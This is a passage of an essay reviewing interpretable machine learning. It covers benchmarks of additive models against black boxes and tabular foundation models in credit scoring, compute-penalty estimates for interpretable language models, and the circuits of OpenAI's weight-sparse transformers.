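*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a crude method, was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to establish a stable order. Knowing a dataset's size, balance and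 other properties did not help predict which method would perform best.

The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap between them and interpretable models. It suggests that comparing black boxes with linear regression alone will make interpretable models look worse than they are, especially when predicting quantities. It also found that searching for the best small decision tree takes about a hundred times as long as building an ordinary one. The extra time hardly matters on tabular data, since every method had to finish its final training within five minutes on one processor core.

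In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues compared a GAM with black boxes on TALENT, a benchmark suite of 300 tabular datasets. Their GAM was made of splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. It came 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification, without its settings being tuned to each dataset. On average it beat an ordinary neural network only slightly, as did the leading models. They also describe an earlier benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven kinds of GAM were competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets.

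However, the spline model is harder to read than a typical GAM. It has a term for every pair of features, and it did worse on some datasets without these pairwise terms. For the 23 features in the FICO data, that means 253 surfaces and 23 curves to inspect. A person could plot any one of them, but hardly anyone would study them all. Some also had bumps where there were no data. The ranking is therefore better evidence about additive models in general than about the short ones a loan officer could check.

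Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested how the models handle cases unlike their training data. They used a search algorithm to remove from each dataset a region that was hard to predict from the remaining rows. They trained the spline model and LightGBM on the remaining rows and tested both on the removed region. They measured performance with R², the share of variation a model explains, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

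Performance dropped less for the spline model than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets when the models moved to the missing region. The average difference in the drop was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), but two datasets contributed more than half of that average, and the median difference was 0.12. This is plausibly because a smooth curve continues sensibly across a gap, while trees fill it with flat steps. The test covered only one black box and numerical data, but it suggests that interpretable models may handle unfamiliar cases better. For a lender whose new customers differ from its old ones, that would matter more than a small lead on familiar cases.

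### Do tabular foundation models reopen the gap?

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. A lender, for example, can give it a table of past loans with known outcomes along with new applications, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. Its predictions depend on both the lender's table and what it learned in pretraining, and nobody can see how it combines the two.

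*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classifiers on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional model, and 0.715 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all of them. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank the defaulter as riskier about 76 times in 100, and logistic regression would do so about 71 or 72 times.

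Neural networks now have a small but consistent advantage in predicting loan default, which is a noisy problem. Rudin had written in 2025 that they "haven't made a dent" on many such problems "because they can't". Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3, a neural network, beats CatBoost by more than 0.01 in AUC, and a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent. The gaps were wider in predicting how much of a defaulted loan the lender will lose. Across seven datasets, the average R² was 0.537 for TabPFN-3, 0.487 for CatBoost and 0.343 for linear regression.

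We can't tell from this study how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because none of its 33 classifiers was a GAM, an EBM or a scoring system. The main interpretable baseline was logistic regression, which can lag simply because it fits only linear effects. Cutting the features into steps raised its AUC by 0.030 on the FICO data. A gain of that size here would remove most of CatBoost's 0.035 lead but still leave logistic regression 0.020 behind TabPFN-3. That assumes the FICO gain carries over to other datasets, which is a guess, and the steps also helped XGBoost. When a dataset had more than 99 usable columns, Baesens and colleagues compressed them into at most 99 blends of the originals. A blend of hundreds of columns isn't a meaningful feature, so Rudin's claim doesn't cover those datasets.

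The foundation models had their largest advantage when data were scarce. With 750 rows, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. By 30,000 rows, its lead over CatBoost had shrunk from 0.023 to 0.009. TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, which matters to banks. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Lenders can correct TabPFN-3's error with a separate calibration step.

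One response is to use the foundation model to build a better interpretable one. Jia and colleagues fitted an earlier version of TabPFN to a dataset, used an attribution tool to find which combinations of features most affected its predictions, and added the most frequent combinations to a GAM as extra terms. They then ranked six models by average error on small regression datasets, where an average rank of 1 would mean coming first every time. TabPFN's average rank was 1.63, compared with 2.26 for an EBM with four of the borrowed terms and 3.30 for XGBoost. Linear regression and a decision tree were both above 4. The interpretable model therefore ranked ahead of the conventional black box but behind the foundation model. Ranks don't show how much the models' errors differed, and all the datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. Some of the borrowed terms can also combine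 three features, which makes them harder to plot than pairs.

Another response is to make the foundation model itself more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last part of such a model with a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. If the model gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two defaulters and 0.3 to someone who repaid, the predicted risk is 70%, and a loan officer can look up all three cases. On 55 TALENT datasets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models.

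The officer still can't see why those three borrowers count as similar, because an opaque transformer calculates the similarity. Guide Labs' language model is also opaque below its concepts. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, which goes further. It takes a table as input and outputs the curves of a GAM, so the finished predictor is an ordinary additive model.

Tabular foundation models have reopened a gap between black boxes and interpretable models, though perhaps a small one. None of these studies compares TabPFN-3 with a well-made GAM on the same credit data, which is the comparison a bank would need.

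### Why a good simple model is likely to exist

Rudin and colleagues have an explanation for why simple models do so well on tables. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime: very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is within a small margin θ of the best one:

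Rashomon set = {models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ}

If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 28% belongs to the set. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that when this set is large, people can infer that it contains a simple model before finding one. For example, if every curve close to a good but wiggly curve also predicts well, and one of those nearby curves is smoother, then the smoother curve predicts well too. The argument therefore requires a large set of good models and a class of simple models that can come close to the complicated ones.

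Noise helps enlarge the Rashomon set. Suppose a complex model is wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 10%. If a fraction ρ of the outcomes then flips at random, as might happen when borrowers fall ill or lose their jobs, a model with error e has error e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ at 20%, the two errors become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With ρ at 40%, they become 41% and 42%, and the simple model is inside a one-point Rashomon set. The complex model still captures the underlying pattern better, but this is much less useful to a lender when chance decides so many outcomes.

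Noise also makes complex models harder to fit. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove a limit on how much worse a good model can do on new data than on its training data:

true error − training error ≤ 2K/(3n) + √(2σ²K/n)

Here n is the number of training cases, σ² is the largest variance of the errors among the good models, and K grows with the logarithm of the number of good models. The limit holds with a high probability chosen in advance, and K also depends on that probability. Noise raises σ². In the example above, flipping 20% of outcomes nearly quadruples the variance of the complex model's errors, from 0.048 to 0.177.

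An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the drop in performance caused by noise and try something simpler, such as a shallower tree. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best tree depth fell. They also observed on 19 datasets, and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions, that a larger share of the models in a simpler class perform close to the best one in that class. This makes it more likely that an even simpler model will also do well.

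This explains the FICO results well, where even the best models were wrong about a quarter of the time. It doesn't guarantee that the simple model will be easy to find or that a person can read it. For example, a smoother polynomial is mathematically simpler, but a loan officer may not understand it.

Tabular foundation models show another limit. Noise can make many models look equally good on the available data, even though some will predict better for new applicants. A foundation model uses information from outside the dataset, which could help it choose among them. This would explain why its lead is largest when there are few rows. A simple model that predicts just as well may still exist, and one way to look for it is to borrow feature combinations from the foundation model.

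Fitting the GAM to the foundation model's predictions would work less well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that approximating a finished model generally reduces accuracy, while learning from real, noisy outcomes need not. A finished model's predictions contain no random noise, so wherever a simpler copy differs from them, the copy is wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid this by taking only a list of feature combinations from TabPFN and fitting the GAM to the actual outcomes.

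### Why the argument is weaker for language and images

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. Whether a photograph contains a chair is fixed, so a model that recognizes more chairs is better. Without noise, fewer models may perform about equally well, which makes it less likely that a simple one is among them.

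Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Handwritten digits are about as free of noise as photographs of chairs, yet *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that almost any method does well on MNIST, the standard handwritten digit dataset. And the text that language models predict is very noisy, since "I had lunch with" has many reasonable continuations.

The amount of data also matters. In the formula above, n appears in both denominators, so more data can offset more noise. A lender may have 10,000 past loans, while developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. Larger language models usually do better on held-out text, so their developers, unlike Semenova's analyst, have no reason to switch to a simpler model class.

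The other condition, that simple models can come close to complex ones, fails more obviously. Take a GAM that judges film reviews from two features: whether the review uses the word "good" or "bad", and whether "not" comes before it. It should give positive scores to "good" and "not bad", and negative scores to "bad" and "not good". But because the model only adds up points for each feature,

score("good") + score("not bad") = score("bad") + score("not good")

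Both sides contain one "good", one "bad" and one "not", so they must be equal. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of points can work.

Adding a term for the pair of features solves this problem, and pairs seem to be enough for tabular data. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried combinations of three or more features in early experiments and saw no significant improvement. In language, the meaning of a word can depend on many others, some of them pages earlier. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of positions and about 166 million groups of three, without counting the different words that could fill them. A GAM with that many terms would be no easier to read than a neural network.

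Token and pixel positions aren't meaningful features either. In a loan file, the missed-payments column means the same thing in every row. The 40th token of a text might be anything, and adding one word at the start shifts every later token. Pixels have the same problem, since moving the camera slightly changes what each one shows. MNIST is a partial exception because its makers centred the digits and scaled them to a standard size, so each pixel plays a similar role in every image.

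Rudin's 2018 article suggests that, even in computer vision, researchers can build some forms of interpretability into a deep network without losing accuracy. It doesn't claim that simple models will match black boxes on raw data such as images. Researchers using this approach have to find meaningful features inside the network because the raw input doesn't provide them. With tabular data, people have already done most of this work by defining features, such as what counts as a missed payment, before anyone trains a model. A language model has to learn its features during training, and requiring those features to be readable might make it less capable.

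## How can the cost of interpretability be measured in compute?

Loss is the usual measure of how much capability a language model gives up for readable features. Compute is a better unit for someone deciding whether to pay for interpretability because it has a price, while a rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.13 means little to them.

The effective-compute penalty, m, is how many times more compute an interpretable design needs to match an ordinary one. To measure it, researchers train an interpretable model, train ordinary models on the same text until one reaches the same loss (or the same benchmark score), and divide:

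m = compute used by the interpretable model ÷ compute used by the ordinary model

The name comes from work on software progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. An interpretable design has the same effect as less efficient software. If m is 8, a developer gets the results an ordinary model would reach with one eighth of the compute. Other papers report the fraction of compute that one design saves over another at equal loss, as *SMELT* (2026) does for a new kind of transformer. That fraction is 1 − 1/m, so if an ordinary model uses 87.5% less compute than an interpretable one, the penalty is 8.

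Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, measured the penalty in two steps. Their ParityTransformer forces part of each layer's input through a small number of active features. A version with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a dense model of the same shape reached with 3 billion, which is 6.7 times as many. Each token also took 1.22 times as long on the same chips. Multiplying the two gives a penalty of about 8. (Strictly, this is a penalty in chip time. It would differ from the penalty in arithmetic if the chips suited one design better than the other.)

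### An early measurement on GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a post-hoc tool in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. The autoencoder describes the activity at one layer with a few active features, then rebuilds the activity from them. To measure how much the rebuilt version left out, the team substituted it for the original activity and ran GPT-4's remaining layers on it. They estimated that the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the penalty was a factor of 10.

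Earlier researchers had compared the increase in loss from splicing in an autoencoder with the increase from setting the layer's activity to zero. On that measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. Made-up numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 9.30, and splicing in the autoencoder raises it to 2.13. The autoencoder avoids 7.17 points of the 7.30-point increase, or 98.2%. But zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, and eliminating the last 0.13 could still take ten times the compute.

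In normal use, people leave GPT-4's original activity in place and only consult the autoencoder, so the model loses no ability. The drawback is that the explanation leaves out part of what the model does.

### Why small gaps in loss are expensive

Loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models on a range of budgets and found that the best loss fell roughly as

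L = a × C^(−0.06)

where C is compute and a is a constant. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by only 13%. If an interpretable model's loss is higher by a fraction δ at the same compute, the penalty is

m = (1 + δ)^(1/0.06) ≈ (1 + δ)^16.7

A gap of 1% costs about 1.2 times the compute, 5% about 2.3 times and 10% about 4.9 times.

This formula assumes that enough compute could bring the loss down to zero. It couldn't, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers often split the loss into a floor, E, which no amount of compute removes, and a part that does shrink:

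L = E + A × C^(−b)

If L is the ordinary model's loss, the penalty becomes

m = ((L + gap − E) / (L − E))^(1/b)

The well-known "Chinchilla" study of 2022 put E at 1.69 and b at 0.154. With those values, the price of a gap depends on how good the ordinary model already is:

| Gap in loss | Penalty with no floor | Penalty if the ordinary model's loss is 3.0 | Penalty if it is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
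| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 3.8 | 25 |

The simple formula works well at a loss of 3.0, which is typical of small research models. At a loss of 2.0, most of the loss is a floor that compute can't remove, and a gap of 5% of the total is about a third of the rest. So the penalty for a design that always had 5% more loss would grow as models improved.

The floor is also hard to estimate precisely. Madsen and colleagues put it at 1.857 for their ordinary models, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. If only the floor in the table changed, moving it across that range would raise the compute equivalent of a 5% gap at a loss of 2.0 from about 3 times to more than 300 times. In a real fit, a higher floor comes with a larger b, which narrows the range. It is much safer to train an ordinary model that matches the interpretable one, because that makes the formula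 unnecessary.

### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Each value of m describes one size of model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure how the efficiency gap between two designs changes with compute, and they found that some gaps grow while others stay about the same. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. With the floor subtracted, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The team extrapolates this to about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. But when they removed several improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, it lost about the same factor of efficiency at every size.

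Each design forms a roughly straight line when the log of its loss above the floor is plotted against log compute. If the lines are parallel, the compute penalty m is constant. If the ordinary design has slope b and the interpretable one b′, m changes in proportion to C^(b/b′ − 1), where C is the ordinary model's training compute. With b at 0.10 and b′ at 0.09, m would rise from 8 when C is 10^20 operations to 37 when C is 10^26.

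To tell the cases apart, researchers have to train both designs at several compute budgets. At each budget they should try several model sizes, because the best split between a larger model and more text may differ between designs, and then compare each design's best results. Madsen and colleagues ran this experiment on Guide Labs' design over three orders of magnitude of compute, with four to six sizes per budget. A wide range matters a lot because over two orders of magnitude, the slopes of 0.10 and 0.09 would change m by a factor of only 1.7, which poor tuning could easily hide. Epoch AI similarly criticizes the LSTM result because it is extrapolated to 10^23 operations from runs of less than 10^17.

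Results from very small models can mislead in the other direction. Guide Labs' concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. A penalty measured on the smallest models would mostly reflect the concept layer's overhead and would appear to shrink as the models grew.

A constant penalty still costs more money each year as training runs get more expensive. With m at 8, matching a $10 million training run costs an extra $70 million, and matching a $1 billion run costs an extra $7 billion.

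### Training costs and running costs

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference (running the finished model) every time somebody uses it. Interpretability can raise these two costs by very different amounts. Most of the ParityTransformer's extra cost comes from needing more training text. The finished model has about as many parameters as the dense model it is compared with, so if the slowdown per token is the same in use as in training, it costs only about 1.2 times as much to run. Gao and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, for both training and inference.

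Suppose a dense model costs $1 million to train and $3 million to run over its lifetime. A design that is 8 times as expensive to train but only 1.2 times as expensive to run would cost $11.6 million in total, or 2.9 times as much. A design that is 8 times as expensive on both would cost $32 million. Running costs matter even more for reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but made inference much more expensive. That improvement would be more expensive to get from a model that is slow to run.

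### From compute to delay

If the effective compute behind the best models grows g-fold a year, an interpretable model with the same budget trails them by

delay in years = log m / log g

If g is 10, a penalty of 8 means a delay of about 11 months, and a penalty of 300 means a delay of about two and a half years.

A tenfold rise is probably a cautious figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress multiplies that, but estimates of it vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety nonprofit, tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability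 and gets the much higher number in its title. Combining fivefold growth in compute with some of these rates gives:

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute, g | Delay if m = 8 | Delay if m = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 3.5-fold | 17.5 | 9 months | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 50 | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 50-fold | 250 | 5 months | 1 year |

Faster progress shortens the delay because each year of it offsets a larger penalty. If g fell to 2, a penalty of 8 would mean a three-year delay. The two sources of growth may also slow down together, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the software progress they could account for to changes that help more at larger scale.

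The formula assumes that interpretable models benefit from the same software progress and have the same budget as frontier models. A smaller budget adds to the delay, just as a penalty does. With g at 10, a project with 1% of the frontier's compute is two years behind even without an interpretability penalty, and a penalty of 8 brings the total to 2.9 years. For a small project, raising more money could therefore reduce the delay more than improving the design.

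### Equal loss and equal ability

Models with nearly the same loss can have different abilities. One variant of the ParityTransformer had a loss of 2.842, against 2.828 for the dense model it was compared with. It predicted the last word of a passage correctly 26.4% of the time, against 29.3% for the dense model, but was slightly better at choosing a plausible ending to a description (37.6% against 37.0%). Matching the models on the first test would therefore give a larger compute penalty than matching them on the second. Mack and colleagues also accepted any dense model within 1% of the target loss, and a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 1.2 times the compute. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains in later training.

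### A weak baseline makes the penalty look small

The dense model in the ParityTransformer comparison was trained on only about 2.3 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb since the Chinchilla study is about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the true penalty is likely above 8. Many leading models are also mixtures of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be about twice as efficient as plain dense transformers. On that estimate, a penalty of 8 against a dense model becomes about 16 against a mixture of experts.

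Poor tuning can also make an interpretable design look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues cite work that used better settings to nearly close the gap between SGD, a simple method of adjusting weights, and the more elaborate Adam in training transformers. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently inferior for this task. Dense transformers have had years of such tuning, so part of any measured penalty for interpretable designs may disappear as they are tuned better.

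Forecasts of how far the extra compute needed for interpretability could fall should not multiply the gains from separate improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that several changes to language models gave a 7.9-fold gain when combined, whereas the product of their individual gains was 21.7-fold.

### What does the extra compute buy?

Researchers use proxies to measure how much easier a model has become to understand. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses an automated test in which a language model describes what activates a neuron, then uses the description to guess which of 20 new text samples activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in the paper's activation-sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The size of the benefit therefore depends on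 which dense model is used for comparison.

A high score can also come from a bad description. The GPT-4 autoencoder paper describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well, although it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. Mack and colleagues cite a more troubling result, that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights scored almost as well as those trained on real ones. Mack and colleagues' own features did worse on this kind of test than features from autoencoders attached to a dense model, but needed fewer edits to change the model's answers. I would give more weight to the edits, because they test whether the model uses the features.

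An interpretable model should be compared with a dense model plus the best post-hoc tools, which keep improving. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons in ordinary models can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one reason to train an autoencoder. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that removes most of the attention connections in a finished model while keeping the original pretraining loss. The circuits that explain the model's behaviour become orders of magnitude smaller. The method covers only attention, but it requires some extra training instead of a whole new model.

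If m is 8, a developer could train the dense model with an eighth of the compute needed to train the interpretable one, and use the other seven eighths to study the dense model. The interpretable design is worth the extra compute only if the developer learns more from it than from that study.

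## How close do sparse language models come to ordinary ones?

Researchers have built sparse language models in which a person can trace some computations connection by connection. The more efficient designs still need several times as much compute as dense models with the same loss, and OpenAI's need 100 to 1,000 times as much. All of these models are small by current standards.

### Two early attempts

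In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing how they respond to their input. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of the layer's total, calculated with exponentials:

outputᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

When two neurons in a layer receive 4 and 1, they output 3.81 and 0.05. Strong signals change little and weak ones nearly vanish, which encourages the network to represent each concept with one neuron instead of spreading it over many. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, more neurons then each responded to a single recognizable concept, and the models predicted text as well as before. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them, and later steps in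 the network can scale weak signals back up.

Codebook features, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2023, require each layer of a network to represent its internal state with a few entries from a long list of directions, called a codebook. Whatever those entries leave out is lost. This produced interpretable features in models of up to 410 million parameters, but it can slow training considerably. When Mack and colleagues put similar codebooks into a 205-million-parameter model, each training token took between 4.6 and 16 times as long, depending on the length of the codebook.

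### How OpenAI trains a model with almost no connections

Gao and colleagues limited the connections between neurons. Their models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and learn from Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

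Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.8, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and can keep only the two largest in magnitude. The 0.8 and −0.5 stay, and the other two become 0. If a later adjustment raises the third weight from 0 to 0.6, it replaces the −0.5, so the network can still change which connections it has.

The team starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. To compensate, they make the network wider, with more neurons but fewer connections per neuron. They also add one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy for people to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

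### How they find a circuit

The team wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` comes after a variable, which depends on whether the variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can do it. They attach a switch to every node, meaning every neuron and every channel that carries a single number into or out of part of a layer. An algorithm then learns which switches to turn off by minimizing

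task loss + c × number of nodes still on

where c sets how much a small circuit matters compared with an accurate one. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. The team normally aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measure the circuit's size by counting its connections.

This search produced the circuit that copies the type of the opening quotation mark to the end of a string. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses. The team thinks that is few enough for someone to find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

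This was the cleanest of three circuits that the team interpreted by hand, all chosen because they looked simple. The channels of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and 59 further components that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of what the models compute remain uninterpreted.

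### What the sparse weights gain and cost

When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Removing more weights from a network of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

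That improvement is the best reason to hope that larger sparse models could be both capable and readable, but it has limits. Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping a model interpretable is still a challenge. They also found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. If this holds at larger sizes, a standard way to improve language models will also make them harder to read.

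Some of the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty is avoidable. For example, the current training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and the team thinks the software could be considerably better. But the team expects a large penalty to remain, because hardware processes scattered zeros inefficiently.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way. In a post announcing the work, they say their main goal is a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Even that would take a lot of compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so with the methods of 2020 and this 100- to 1,000-fold penalty, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26.

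### Bridges to dense models

To study an existing dense model through a sparse one, Gao and colleagues train a bridge between the two at each step of each layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back.

Even if a bridge translates activity accurately at one layer, the two models could then do different things with it, so the team also runs hybrids. Each hybrid passes text through the first few layers of one model, then a bridge, then the remaining layers of the other. Training pushes each hybrid's predictions towards those of the dense model.

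In one test, the team gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line starts with a word such as "while" or "if" and so should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

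Two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model are weak evidence that the sparse model works like the dense one throughout. The team suggests using bridges on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. If that works, developers can keep using dense models and train sparse ones only to study the dense ones.

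### How many single weights can people interpret?

The 20 tasks cover a tiny part of what the models do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, instead samples weights from across the network and tests whether a short rule can describe when each one matters.

The method removes one weight and records which predictions change most. A language model looks at those places in the text and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters on the words "import" and "from". To pass, a rule must meet three conditions:

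- Restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%.
- The rule applies to no more than half of the text.

The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten new samples of text and counts only the weights that pass reliably:

| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
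|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times the dense one's share of interpretable weights. The first column shows how easily a language model can find a rule that fits by chance, especially for dense models.

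The rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters whenever the text is inside an open string, and the true shares could be higher. But a rule predicts only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, so by its count the great majority of all parameters are interpretable. But a zero weight contributes nothing to the model's behaviour, so interpreting it doesn't help explain that behaviour.

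### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

Pruning searches through an enormous number of combinations of nodes, so it could find one that does the task differently from the full model.

In February 2026 a researcher repeated OpenAI's experiment on small models trained on children's stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, although the advantage was weak on one of the three tasks. But pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough to do this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten.

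Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two strategies give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On those sentences the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits used the second name, so they were almost always wrong on those sentences and would have misled anyone who relied on them to predict the full model's answers.

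These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter standard, which requires that giving an irrelevant node any value it takes on other text leaves the result unchanged. They did check that deleting a circuit badly damages the model, which shows that the model uses those nodes but not that it uses them in the way the circuit suggests. In reply to the replication, another researcher suggested switching off many different sets of nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary, so that a circuit can't rely on one convenient combination. It is not yet known whether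 sparse circuits would still be 16 times smaller under a test like that.

The deletion check doesn't always succeed either. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own weight-sparse model and looked for circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, deleting the circuit barely hurt performance or improved it. About 68% of their model's weights were zero, making it much less sparse than OpenAI's, so this result may be weak evidence about the sparsest models.

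### Making a finished model sparse

Yan and colleagues also found a much cheaper way to get sparse connections. They take a finished dense model and replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

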